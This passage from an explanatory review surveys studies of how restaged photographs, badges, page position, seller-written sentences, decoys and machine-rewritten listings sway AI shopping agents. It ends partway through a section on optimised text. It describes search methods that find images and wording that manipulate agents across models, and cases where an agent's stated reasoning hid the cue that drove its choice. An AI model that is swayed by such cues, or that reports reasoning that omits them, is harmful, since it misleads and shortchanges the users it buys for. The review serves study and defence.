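A list of themes could still misrepresent why the pictures won, because a search also makes changes that have no effect. Cherep and colleagues tested the list by writing the themes into a single instruction for each task and applying it once, without a search. For hotels and houses, the resulting pictures performed closer to the searched ones than plain single edits did. For job candidates, they did slightly better than the searched ones. On 20 new photographs per task, the themed instructions again beat the plain edit in three of the four tasks.

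Products were the exception, because using one list of themes for everything from backpacks to beds did worse than the plain instruction to make the product more appealing. The researchers suspected that different products need different settings, so they wrote separate themes for each category. The resulting pictures scored 59.2%, against 55.9% for a plain edit and 35.9% for the originals. The researchers treat this as strong support for their explanation, but the 3.3-point advantage over the plain edit had a p-value of about 0.1, so it could easily be noise.

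A seller who copies the finished list for houses or hotels gets much of the benefit of the search without running it. The pictures that worked on one judge also worked on eight other models, so the seller doesn't need to know which model the buyer's agent runs on.

### Whether people fall for the same pictures

Cherep and colleagues also recruited 154 people online. Of these, 64 chose between originals, single edits and pictures produced by search, and 50 compared the final pictures from the three search methods. The other 40 took part in a test of image normalisation, a proposed defence. The results of the first experiment can be compared directly with those of the models. The model scores below are simple averages over all nine models.

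| Search method | Chooser | Original | Single edit | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | models | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| | people | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | models | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| | people | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| CVPO | models | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| | people | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

A single edit shifted people's choices at least as much as it shifted the models' choices. On this evidence, ordinary flattering photography sways a VLM no more easily than it sways the person using it to shop.

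The search had less effect on people than on models. It added 0.10 to 0.20 to the models' scores, depending on the method. For people, it added nothing with VisualTextGrad, 0.13 with VisualFeedbackDescent and 0.08 with CVPO, though the CVPO gain just missed statistical significance. Some of what the search finds therefore seems to influence models more than it influences people.

The second human experiment gives stronger evidence of a difference between people and models. It compared the final pictures from the three methods against each other. Qwen-3-VL gave CVPO's pictures a score of 0.77 and VisualTextGrad's 0.13, and the gap between those two methods was at least 0.25 for every model. People scored the same two methods 0.52 and 0.51. A study of 50 people could miss a small gap, but it would be unlikely to miss one as large as the models' gap.

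The themes may explain this. VisualTextGrad tended to give hotels beige and grey palettes, cushions and books, while CVPO used velvet, marble, gold columns and performers in formal dress. Perhaps extra luxury continued to influence the models' choices after it had stopped influencing people's. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

Some of the agreement between people and models comes from the wording of the task. During the search, one of CVPO's judge prompts asked which version would make more people want to buy the product. A model that answers this question well will choose what people like. The test prompts asked for a recommendation, but the prompt for houses still cast the model as an estate agent recommending a property to buyers. A user who asks an agent to find the best-built backpack is asking about quality rather than popular appeal. The experiments include no choices with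 a correct answer, such as a better product shown in a worse photograph, so they don't measure how much worse off a user would be if restaged photographs swayed the agent.

The taste that models share with people also has limits when the visual cue is subtle. In *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, Tsai and Lai (2026) reran six published marketing experiments on logos and colours, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini to simulate participants with an assigned age, gender and location. Both models recognised the visual features, for example by rating angular logos as more angular, but neither reproduced more than two of the six human effects.

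Like people, GPT-5.4-mini judged a sofa more comfortable when its logo was round and a product larger when its colours were strong. GPT-4o-mini favoured the angular logo for the sofa, with the explanation that it suggested better support. Models may therefore favour sunsets and houseplants as people do but respond differently to a logo's shape. Both models are small, and a larger one might match people's responses more closely.

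Tsai and Lai also found that the simulated customers agreed with each other far more than real ones do. With GPT-5.4-mini, all the simulated students who saw the round logo rated the sofa's durability at 7. No set-up produced even half the spread in people's answers, including those where the researchers put the human findings into the prompt. This uniformity can make an agent a better target for sellers than a person, even if the agent is no easier to fool than the average person. Human buyers disagree, so a picture that appeals to one may put off the next. If millions of shoppers use agents built on the same model, a picture that works on one copy will probably work on most of them.

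### Whether the item stayed the same

All of these results depend on the item being the same before and after the edit. To check this, the researchers gave online participants ten originals and ten final versions for each job and asked them to pair them up. Two people attempted each of the 400 pairs, and both got it wrong in only 11 cases. Ten of those were job candidates, and one was a frying pan that closely resembled another item in the set.

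The matching task shows that an item remained recognisable among nine others, but it gives little evidence about whether the buyer would get the same thing. The editor added swimming pools to houses, for example, and anyone could still match such a house to its original. The CVPO themes for houses include patios, fire pits, pergolas and outdoor kitchens, along with changes to siding, garage doors and porticos, which are arguably part of the structure that the instruction was meant to protect.

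The same problem is milder for hotels. Unlike the buyer of a flat, a hotel guest gets to use the furniture in the picture, so a better chair is part of the stay. Pictures of breakfast trays and champagne might also suggest that these come with the room.

Some edits to product photographs can be informative. One theme from VisualFeedbackDescent was showing a wallet open, with cash, IDs and credit cards inside. The picture shows what the wallet holds, and a shopper could reasonably prefer it to a picture of a closed one. A hand beside a product shows its scale. Other themes, such as changes of material and added promotional text, are harder to defend.

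Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance is unclear. They define the item as the underlying asset and allow changes to "minor amenities", some of which could be rational reasons to prefer an option. They treat these amenities as details that picture editing could change on real platforms. That describes the threat fairly, but it groups sellers who stage a house, for example by waiting for sunset to photograph it, with sellers who lie about it by editing in a pool that does not exist.

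The scores for houses and hotels are therefore better read as upper estimates of what honest staging can do. It is unclear how far they overstate it, because the researchers extracted themes only from the final pictures, and the published lists don't show how often a single edit added something of real value. This problem affects the product results less on the whole, because a shopper who buys a backpack gets neither the mountain behind it nor the model wearing it. People also resisted the edits most for products. In the human experiment, originals scored between 0.35 and 0.42 for products, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for job candidates.

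More controlled edits could settle the question. *TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) describes a shop simulator with a tool that alters only chosen pixels in a photograph of a real shelf, for example to swap two packs or add a sign. Any change in the model's choices must then come from that edit. A researcher could do the same with the two-room flat by pasting a sofa into the photograph of the empty living room, leaving every other pixel unchanged, and asking the model again.

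### Restyling the page instead of the photograph

Researchers can also keep the item and its photograph fixed and change how the page displays them. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved copies of five real pages: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news articles on NPR. On each page they changed only the first item's styling code, which controls features such as colour, size and font, and kept the words and price the same. Four agents scrolled through each version 50 times and clicked on an item.

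A coloured background behind the item raised its selection share by an average of 11.7 percentage points across seven colours. Compared with showing the item in a box shrunk to 0.8 times its normal size, enlarging the box to 1.2 times raised the share by 12 points, and enlarging it to 1.5 times raised it by 20. Most changes of font and text colour made little difference.

Some effects were much larger than the averages. OpenAI's computer-use agent chose the unaltered item 36% of the time and the same item on an orange background 50% of the time. GLM-4.1v-9B's rate rose from 28% to 77% with a green background but fell to 6% with one shade of purple. Yu and colleagues tested 48 variants, so the most extreme results partly reflect luck. Even so, the colour effect appeared with several colours and several agents.

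They also checked whether the agents mentioned the item in their written reasoning. Variants that attracted more clicks often attracted more mentions too, but with the green background, GLM-4.1v-9B's clicks nearly tripled while its mentions of the item fell slightly, from 41% to 40%. A user who read that agent's reasoning would have seen no sign that the colour mattered.

These tricks benefit different people than staged photographs do. A seller on Amazon can replace a picture, but the marketplace controls the card's color and could sell an orange highlight as advertising.

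When Yu and colleagues blurred an item's whole card, including its text, agents chose the item much less often. Blurring only the photograph usually changed the selection share little, which suggests that the agents relied mainly on the words. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, for which slightly blurring the photograph cut the selection share from 32% to 6%.

*Beyond Relevance* (2026) similarly found that adding pictures to titles made only small and inconsistent differences to the quality of models' product recommendations on Amazon data, although it helped a good deal with videos. This does not measure susceptibility, because a picture can change a choice without making it better or worse on average. Still, *Visual Persuasion* gave models only pictures, and a staged photograph probably matters less in a full listing, which also contains a price, ratings and a description.

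The most recent study, *Seeing Like a Shopper* (November 2026), tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna on images of a shop shelf holding 12 products. Each product appeared in every position, which separates the product's appeal from the effect of its place on the shelf. The models' preferences among photographed products only partly matched their preferences when they saw the names alone, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.60, so these newer models do respond to what is in the picture.

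They responded much more to a crude signal, a yellow frame around one product, which multiplied that product's selection share by 4.4 to 5.8. A product that began with an even share of one in 12 would end up with 37% to 48%. That is an increase of roughly 2 units on the logit scale, more than the 1.27 that the full photographic search achieved with Gemini 3 Pro. A "SALE" ribbon multiplied the share by about 2.4 for GPT-6 Luna, and making the pack 30% larger raised it by about 40% for Qwen3.8-Flash.

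The yellow frame may work by hinting at which product the user means, rather than by making the product more attractive. Software for web agents often draws boxes around the objects that a model should attend to, and people circle things in pictures when they ask about them, so a model could reasonably interpret the frame the same way. If so, the frame acts more like an instruction than like staging, but a seller who put one in a product photograph might still benefit.

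The user's request also strongly affected which product the models chose. When it named a specific need that only one of the 12 products met, the three models chose that product 90% to 96% of the time, regardless of its position. When the prompt gave no budget, prices barely affected the models' choices, even though the models could read them. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, a 1% price increase cut a product's selection share by 2.3% to 5.6%.

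The frame and the named need were tested separately, so it remains unknown how well a clear request protects against a strong visual cue. The prompts in *Visual Persuasion* included neither a need nor a budget, which gave the photographs about as much influence as they could have. A request for a waterproof backpack under $80 would rule out many well-staged products, but the photographs could still determine which of the qualifying backpacks the model chooses.

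## Badges, endorsements, decoys and page position

A user's requirements may narrow a page of backpacks to five or six. The store decides which of these goes in the top row and which gets an "Overall Pick" badge, and each seller decides whether to write "our best-selling model" in the description. An agent may be much more likely to buy the same backpack in one position on the page than in another.

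### A shop that shuffles its shelves

Ordinary sales records can't show how much a product's position affects its sales, because stores put popular products at the top. ACES, Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, avoids this problem by randomly shuffling the eight products around the grid in each trial. It also varies their prices, ratings and review counts, and assigns badges at random. A good product is equally likely to appear anywhere on the grid, so if a model keeps choosing from the top row, it is responding to position.

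The researchers then fit a logit model to the choices. It gives product $j$ the utility

$$U_j=P_j+B_j-b\ln(\text{price}_j)+r\,(\text{rating}_j)+n\ln(\text{reviews}_j)+\theta_j$$

where $P_j$ is the value of the product's position, $B_j$ is the value of its badges, and $\theta_j$ is the product's own constant. Each AI model gets its own set of weights, estimated from almost 4,000 pages.

In the October 2025 version of the paper, the top row has a coefficient of 1.224 for Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose all eight products are identical, and ignore differences between columns. A bottom-row product then has a weight of $e^0=1$ and a top-row product a weight of $e^{1.224}\approx3.40$, so their selection shares are

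$$\frac{3.40}{4\times3.40+4\times1}\approx19\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{4\times3.40+4\times1}\approx6\%$$

Products in the top row get about 77% of the sales, even when they are no better than the others. Column position also matters. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second or third column of the top row raised its selection share with Claude Sonnet 4 about fivefold, from 4.5%. Moving it to the top left corner produced only half that increase.

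The fitted weights also show how a product's selection share would change from 10% if one of its attributes changed. The last row of this table follows from the price coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
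| Price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. Their sensitivity to price was close to what economists find for people choosing between brands. But the badge, which the software had assigned at random, let a product cost 92% more without losing selection share with Claude Sonnet 4, 65% more with GPT-4.1 and 138% more with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of roughly 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

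An advertisement can move a product to a better position, but its "Sponsored" tag makes agents less likely to choose the product. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to the log-odds of selection and the tag subtracts 0.135, which together raise a 10% selection share to about 25%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move adds only about 0.34 and the tag subtracts 0.263, so the share rises from 10% to about 11%. A seller who doesn't know which model the buyer's agent runs on can't tell whether the advertisement is worth paying for.

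Two results from Allouah and colleagues count against explaining the preference for the top row as a reasonable inference about quality. If a real store ranks by relevance, a high position is evidence of quality, and an agent with no other guidance might use it. But when the models were told to ignore position, the top of the page kept most of its advantage. Position also mattered in an image-free list of product data, where Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. It is hard to see why a shopper inferring quality from position would favour the third item.

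A further instruction to ignore position and put price first made the models much more sensitive to price and weakened the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position effect remained. A user can therefore get a cheaper product by asking for one, but telling the model to ignore the layout doesn't reliably stop the layout from influencing its choice.

All these figures are for models from 2025. The latest version of the study also tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and found badge effects in the same direction. Position effects remained strong but varied between model versions. A model update could change the products' market shares even if the page stayed the same.

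Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. Some models penalised products in the middle of the list, and more reasoning reduced that penalty in all of those models. More reasoning costs more per purchase, so cheap or free shopping agents may be the most affected by a store's layout.

### Sentences that sway a choice

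A seller controls its product's description but usually can't put the product in the top row or give it the store's badge. In ACES, some sellers gained sales just by letting an AI rewrite the description. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler change, placing single sentences under a product's title.

Their software, ABxLab, alters a web shop's pages before the agent reads them. The agent compares two products in separate browser tabs, reading text only, and puts one in the basket. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products and ten sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!" and a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick. Each sentence appeared under the first product, the second product or neither, giving 1,500 combinations. They ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models, including further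 rounds in which the two products had equal ratings, or equal ratings and prices.

Thirty people recruited online made 50 choices each from the original pairs. A product's chance of winning changed by 4 percentage points when it came first, 5 when it had a higher rating, 9.4 when it had a lower price and 9.9 when it had an added sentence. The largest of the corresponding effects on agents exceeded 90 points. With two products, a 90-point gap means the favoured one wins about 95% of the time. Cherep and colleagues say the agents were often three to ten or more times as susceptible as people.

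"Susceptible" is the wrong word for much of this behaviour. When two products are similar, most users want the cheaper or better-rated one, and a person who picks it only slightly more often than chance is not an example of good judgement. Several of the added sentences also change the terms of sale, and an agent should respond to free shipping, a free second item or a ban on returns. The effects of product order and popularity claims are better evidence of how presentation affects agents than the overall average is.

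The gap between people and agents may also be due more to noise in people's choices than to agents' gullibility. In the logit formula, a presentation term of 1 gives one of two otherwise identical products a 73% chance of being chosen. If the random part of the choice is three times as large, the same term gives only a 58% chance. People who click through 50 imaginary purchases get bored and disagree with each other, and both pull the measured effect towards zero. Tsai and Lai found that simulated shoppers agree with each other far more than real ones do.

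The result has support beyond one set of online volunteers. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* adapted an existing human decision task and tested defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. Weak cues that shifted people's behaviour slightly had larger effects on the models' choices. With restaged photographs, however, a single edit influenced people at least as much as models. Agents and their users therefore seem to differ more in how they respond to text than to pictures, although nobody has compared the two in the same experiment with the same people.

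Most choices in ABxLab and ACES have no correct answer, so neither directly shows how much a cue harms the user. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses choices that have a correct answer. Each of its 200 shopping tasks starts from a request with several requirements, such as brand, material and colour. One option meets them all, and each of the others misses one. The researchers attach a cue to one of the worse options and count how often the model still picks the right product. The table shows accuracy before and after the cue is added.

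| Cue on a worse product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon: a claim of high sales | 86.5% → 62.5% | 84.0% → 55.5% | 86.0% → 66.5% | 89.5% → 71.0% |
| Authority: a prestigious brand | 86.5% → 76.5% | 93.5% → 84.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 84.0% |
| Marketing: a flash sale or low stock | 86.5% → 84.0% | 72.0% → 72.5% | 86.0% → 68.0% | 89.5% → 90.0% |

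A claim of high sales lowered every model's accuracy by at least 18 points. For GPT-4o, about one purchase in five went from right to wrong because of a sentence irrelevant to the user's request.

The smaller differences are less reliable. Before any cue is added, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy ranges from 72% to 94% across the paper's shopping tests, though these baselines should be closer together. The authority test also presents a generic product as made by an invented "super brand", so it measures whether the model believes a false claim about the product. The marketing text includes phrases such as "90% OFF", which GPT-4o could have read as a fact about the price.

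Position had little effect in these tasks. Moving a worse option to the start or end of the list lowered the models' scores by at most 3 points, compared with the large effects in ACES. This is probably because the ACES user states no requirements, while Tang and colleagues' user lists requirements that give the model a better basis for choosing than the layout.

Requirements protect an agent against misleading cues only if one option meets them clearly better than the others. Tang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as a recruiter choosing between candidates. When the best candidate met one more of three criteria than the others, a false endorsement by an authority cut accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%. When the best candidate met two more, accuracy stayed at about 99%. A cue can therefore do most of its damage when options are nearly equal, as most products are after a shopping site has filtered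 a search.

Training a model to reason did not remove the weakness. Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with a version of similar size trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning model started with higher accuracy in the popularity test, 87.5% against 82.5%, but both fell to 66.5% with the popularity claim. Wadi and Ma's results show that more reasoning can weaken a position effect, but a reasoning model may treat a popularity claim as a reason for its choice. Adding a warning about such tricks to GPT-4o's instructions reduced the accuracy lost to the popularity claim from 19.5 points to 8.5.

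### What a cue is worth in money

Selection shares have a ceiling. If a badge and a slogan each win 100% of the time, the shares look the same even if the slogan would lose to a small discount and the badge would survive a large one. Buecheler and colleagues published an audit in October 2026 that gets round this by making the cue compete against price. For headphones, it works like this:

1. Take two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications.
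2. Add one sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts", to the description of one of them.
3. Ask the model which it would recommend, "Left" or "Right".
4. Repeat the question so that each product carries the sentence equally often and appears on each side equally often.
5. Raise the price of the product with the sentence in steps, from 2% to 26% above its rival, and repeat the whole procedure at each price.
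6. Find the premium at which the model recommends that product half the time.

The fourth step, counterbalancing, keeps a preference for the left-hand card or for one pair of headphones from being mistaken for a preference for the sentence. The sixth step requires interpolation, because the 50% crossing usually falls between two tested prices. If the product wins 60% of trials at a 12% premium and 20% at an 18% premium, a straight line between those points reaches 50% at a 13.5% premium, which would be the cue's price-equivalent.

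Testing each cue took 1,152 trials on six pairs of products. The full audit included 113,472 trials with seven models, plus separate tests of an eighth. GPT-4o, the reference model, received every cue. The figures below show what some of the sentences would be worth on a $100 pair of headphones.

| Sentence added for GPT-4o | Extra price it offsets |
|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | $0.70 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | $1.30 |
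| "Only a few left in stock." | $1.60 |
| A neutral factual sentence | $2.00 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | $12.90 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | $19.80 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | $21.40 |

At equal prices, GPT-4o recommended the product with the cue at least 95% of the time in six of the conditions. The price-equivalents of the cues in those conditions ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% ($1.60 to $21.40 on the $100 headphones). An audit that counted only wins would have rated "Only a few left in stock" as highly as the claim of 100,000 customers. Even a product with a neutral sentence added won almost every trial at equal prices, because the model had no other difference to choose by, but it stopped winning once it cost about 2% more.

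Expert recommendations had much more effect when the expertise was relevant to the product. The audio experts' recommendation was worth 1.9% on a coffee machine, while the same claim from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. The amount of text mattered less, as a best-seller claim still offset 10.6% on headphones against a neutral sentence of the same length. Combining cues from different families gave roughly the sum of their separate effects, though with six pairs the audit could have missed a moderate interaction.

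Other models had different weak points. The next table gives price-equivalents for headphones. Its second column shows how often each model recommended the more expensive of two identical products when the price gap was 10% and no cue was present.

| Model | Picks the dearer twin | Best-seller, 10,000 customers | Expert recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
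| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Price had almost no effect on the choices of Amazon's Nova Micro, so its figure of over 110% reflects low price sensitivity more than a strong preference for best-sellers. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most cues had little or no effect on it, but the claim of 100,000 customers had the same effect as a 15.4% difference in price.

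Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet's low figure for experts to a steep response to price, because the model did favor endorsed products when prices were equal. That may be right, but their control can't establish it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet both picked the more expensive of two otherwise identical products 1% of the time, but the endorsement was worth twelve times as much to GPT-4o. A 10% price gap is enough to make both models almost always choose the cheaper product, so the control has the same kind of ceiling effect that the audit was designed to avoid. Tests with smaller gaps would show whether Claude Sonnet is more sensitive to price than GPT-4o.

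These percentages are also far below those from ACES, where an "Overall Pick" badge offset 65% of the price for GPT-4.1. The badge may be more persuasive than a seller's sentence, but the set-up explains much of the difference. In ACES, the products differ in many ways, and price has a weight $b$ of about 1.6. In the audit, the products differ in little but price, and GPT-4o's 1% implies a $b$ of nearly 50. For the badge's presentation term of 0.802, the formula $e^{S/b}-1$ gives 65% with the ACES weight and less than 2% with the audit weight.

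So a cue's price-equivalent depends on the setting as well as on the cue and the model. The audit's figures suit a buyer choosing between near-identical phone cables from rival sellers. Flats are never identical, so choosing between them is closer to the setting in ACES, and a cue could be worth much more there.

The researchers used the same method to measure the value of being listed first as a percentage of price. First place was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the price-sensitive models, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro. GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of all trials, and in about 65% when the cue was weak. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product about 97% of the time whatever the researchers wrote, so they left it out of comparisons between models. Its overall selection share for any cue was close to one half, which would look like impartiality to anyone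 who hadn't checked the order.

Order can also strengthen a cue. For GPT-4o, the expert recommendation had a price-equivalent of 25.7% on the first product and 13.1% on the second. With images, the preference for the first option became almost automatic, so the researchers could not estimate a price-equivalent for image cues, such as a staged photograph, in this audit.

The exact figures are less reliable than the number of trials suggests. Estimates for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10.0% on one pair of headphones to more than 26% on another. Rewording the question changed the estimates for the strong cues by up to about 8 points. The audit is precise enough to separate cues worth a dollar or two from cues worth $10 or $20, but not a cue worth $19.80 from one worth $21.40. It also used older models, and no one has yet repeated it on models released in late 2026.

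### Best-seller claims as evidence

A best-seller claim can carry real information, so its price-equivalent doesn't measure the effect of presentation alone. How much weight the claim deserves depends on who makes it and what they would lose by making it falsely. Here the seller writes it and the agent can't check it. A seller of bad headphones can type the same words, and if every seller did, they would carry no information. An "Overall Pick" badge is better evidence in principle, because the store awards it and has some reputation to lose. In Tang and colleagues' test, the models didn't make such distinctions, and a popularity claim pulled them away from a product that fitted the request better.

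A cleaner test compares two wordings of the same fact. GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% premium for headphones described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over a matching pair described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". For coffee machines, it still preferred the "keep" version at a 26% premium, the highest tested in the audit.

Among the other models, the same wording had an effect of 9.3% on Claude Haiku, 7.6% on Claude Sonnet and 1.6% on GPT-4o mini, and no effect on Llama 3.3 70B or Jev. For GPT-4o, stating a proportion as a percentage rather than a fraction made no difference, and neither did converting a rating to another scale. The mention of returning, with its hint of disappointment, did influence it.

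A seller's choice of words could still be a clue, but $22 on a $100 product is a lot to pay for it when both listings give the same return rate of one in ten. Psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) that a person who calls a glass half empty may be telling you that it used to be full. Perhaps a seller who mentions returns has likewise had trouble with them.

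At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the "keep" framing only 72% of the time, compared with 95% for the scarcity sentence, even though the framing's price-equivalent was 14 times higher. A single logit curve can't produce this pattern, because a larger $S$ would raise both the choice rate and the price-equivalent. The framing probably has a large effect on some pairs or in some positions and little on others, while scarcity gives a small advantage almost everywhere. Either average would therefore be a poor guide to what a particular seller could gain.

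Scarcity is also where agents depart most clearly from the usual advice to marketers. A scarcity cue was worth at most 2% to any model in the audit, and Claude Sonnet avoided the product that carried it, choosing it in 19% of trials at equal prices. ACES found a zero or slightly negative effect for its scarcity tag. "Only a few left" gives buyers a reason to hurry, which an agent that is about to buy anyway doesn't need.

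### Decoys

A store, or a seller with several listings, can also promote a product by changing the alternatives to it. Suppose buyers are evenly split between a 60-square-metre flat that costs $200,000 and a 72-square-metre flat that costs $240,000. The agent selling the larger flat then lists a third, with 70 square metres, at $245,000. Nobody should want the third flat, because it is smaller and more expensive than the 72-square-metre one. If adding it leads more buyers to choose the 72-square-metre flat, the new listing is a decoy and the change is called an attraction effect.

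The compromise effect instead relies on an extreme option. Adding a 95-square-metre flat at $320,000 makes the 72-square-metre flat the middle choice. The 72-square-metre flat may then gain buyers who now see it as the safe choice, even though some buyers would take the larger one.

Under the plain logit rule, neither kind of gain is possible. If the decoy's utility is 2 units below that of the other two flats, their shares fall from 50% to about 47% each and the decoy takes the remaining 6%. Under the general principle economists call regularity, adding an option can't raise the probability of choosing an existing one. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that people violate this principle when choosing between products such as cars, restaurants and beers.

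In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky gave two examples of how an added option can shift choices among the existing ones. Offered $6 or an elegant pen, 36% of participants took the pen. When the researchers added a less attractive pen, 46% took the elegant one and only 2% took the other. In a test of the compromise effect, participants chose equally often between two cameras priced at about $170 and $240. After the researchers added a $470 model, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the cheapest.

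The attraction effect is less dependable than its fame suggests. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it readily when they described the options with numbers, but it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or experienced the options directly. A decoy may therefore have little effect on a person scrolling through photographs of flats, but an agent that reads size and price from a data file gets the options in the form that produced the effect in people.

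Language models also show the decoy effect. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), Kremena Valkanova and Pencho Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. Both models were more likely to choose a candidate when an inferior version of that candidate was added, and a warning about decoys did not remove the effect. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested for the decoy effect and two other biases in the GPT, Mistral and T5 families. Biases were stronger in the versions trained to follow instructions, which are the ones people use as assistants.

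Those models are old by late 2026 standards, and the larger shopping experiments provide little evidence about decoys. The price-equivalent audit and the main ABxLab trials offer only two products at a time, and a decoy would have to be a third. ACES shows eight products on the page, but its fitted formula assumes regularity, so a decoy's effect on a neighbouring product would be absorbed into the estimates for other terms.

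A researcher could easily test for a decoy effect by taking one of Buecheler and colleagues' matched pairs, recording each product's selection share, and adding a third listing that is slightly worse than product A in every respect. If product A's share rose above its level in the two-way choice, the decoy would have influenced the agent's selection. Extracting attributes into a table would not prevent this on its own, since a decoy works through true figures for size and price, which the table would still show side by side.

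## Listings rewritten by machine to win AI buyers

A seller doesn't need to know in advance which sentence will sway an agent. A language model can find one by trial and error, as long as it gets to see the results. For the two-room flat, the procedure could run like this:

1. An AI writer receives the flat's description, the rival listings and a count of how often AI assistants shortlisted each one.
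2. It rewrites the description.
3. The owner publishes the new text and counts the shortlistings again.
4. The owner keeps the new text if the count rose, and gives the writer the new figures for another attempt.

Marketers call rewriting listings to win AI buyers "generative engine optimisation", after the older trade of writing web pages to rank well on Google. Cherep and colleagues ran much the same search on photographs, but guided it with a judge model's verdicts instead of sales or rankings.

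Sellers already routinely use AI to rewrite listings. Marketplace Pulse's *How Marketplace Sellers Are Using AI* describes a 2026 survey in which 63.5% of marketplace sellers used AI to optimise listings. But the most common answer about results, given by 25.4%, was that AI had not yet produced anything measurable. Modern Retail (2025) reports that six Mars Wrigley brands gained an average of 8% in search visibility while the company experimented with AI optimisation on Amazon. That figure comes from the company itself and doesn't measure sales.

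Broader evidence comes from Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* summarises a study by Kawin Ethayarajh and Giulio Frey of more than six million listings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They measured, in bits, how much a listing's text helps a language model predict a decision about the item. One bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The average rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. The text became slightly less informative to people, but the change was not statistically significant. Some sellers may have written for machines on purpose, while others may have copied successful rivals or let ChatGPT write their listings. The before-and-after comparison doesn't distinguish between these causes.

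### One rewrite in a mock shop

Allouah and colleagues tested a single pass of the loop in ACES, their mock shop. A shopping agent first chose from the same eight products 200 times, with their positions reshuffled each time. The researchers then picked one product that had some sales and gave a second model the page, the product's features and every competitor's selection share. They told this model to make the description more appealing to the agent without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The shopping agent then repeated its 200 choices with the new text and the same shuffles, so only the description had changed.

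In the October 2025 version of the study, the average gain was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in 75% of the combinations of product category and shopping model, but the gains in the rest were often large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad sold to GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover sold to Gemini. Columbia Business School describes the edits as mostly rewordings or a new order of features. The latest version of the study still concludes that simple edits tailored to the shopper's query can bring significant gains in market share.

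"No significant difference" is a weaker finding than "no effect". For a product that starts with an even share of 12.5%, 200 trials before and 200 after can reliably detect only a gain of about 10 percentage points, or somewhat less if reusing the shuffles removed some of the noise. A rewrite that raised sales by a third could therefore have gone unnoticed. Still, a seller who pays for one rewrite should usually expect little gain, though one who can run the loop many times and discard the failures can do better than the average.

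### Optimised text against five ranking models

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with more realistic requests. They collected 13,746 shopping questions from a Reddit forum about durable products and paired each with ten Amazon listings. A ranking model ranked the ten listings, a writing model rewrote one of them, and the ranking model ranked them again. The writing model wasn't given the shopper's question, because a real seller can't know what future shoppers will ask. A listing that moved from sixth place to fourth scored +2.

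The simplest strategy was a one-sentence instruction to optimise the description so that a language model would rank the product above similar ones. The table shows the average number of places gained over 2,000 tests for five of the seven writers.

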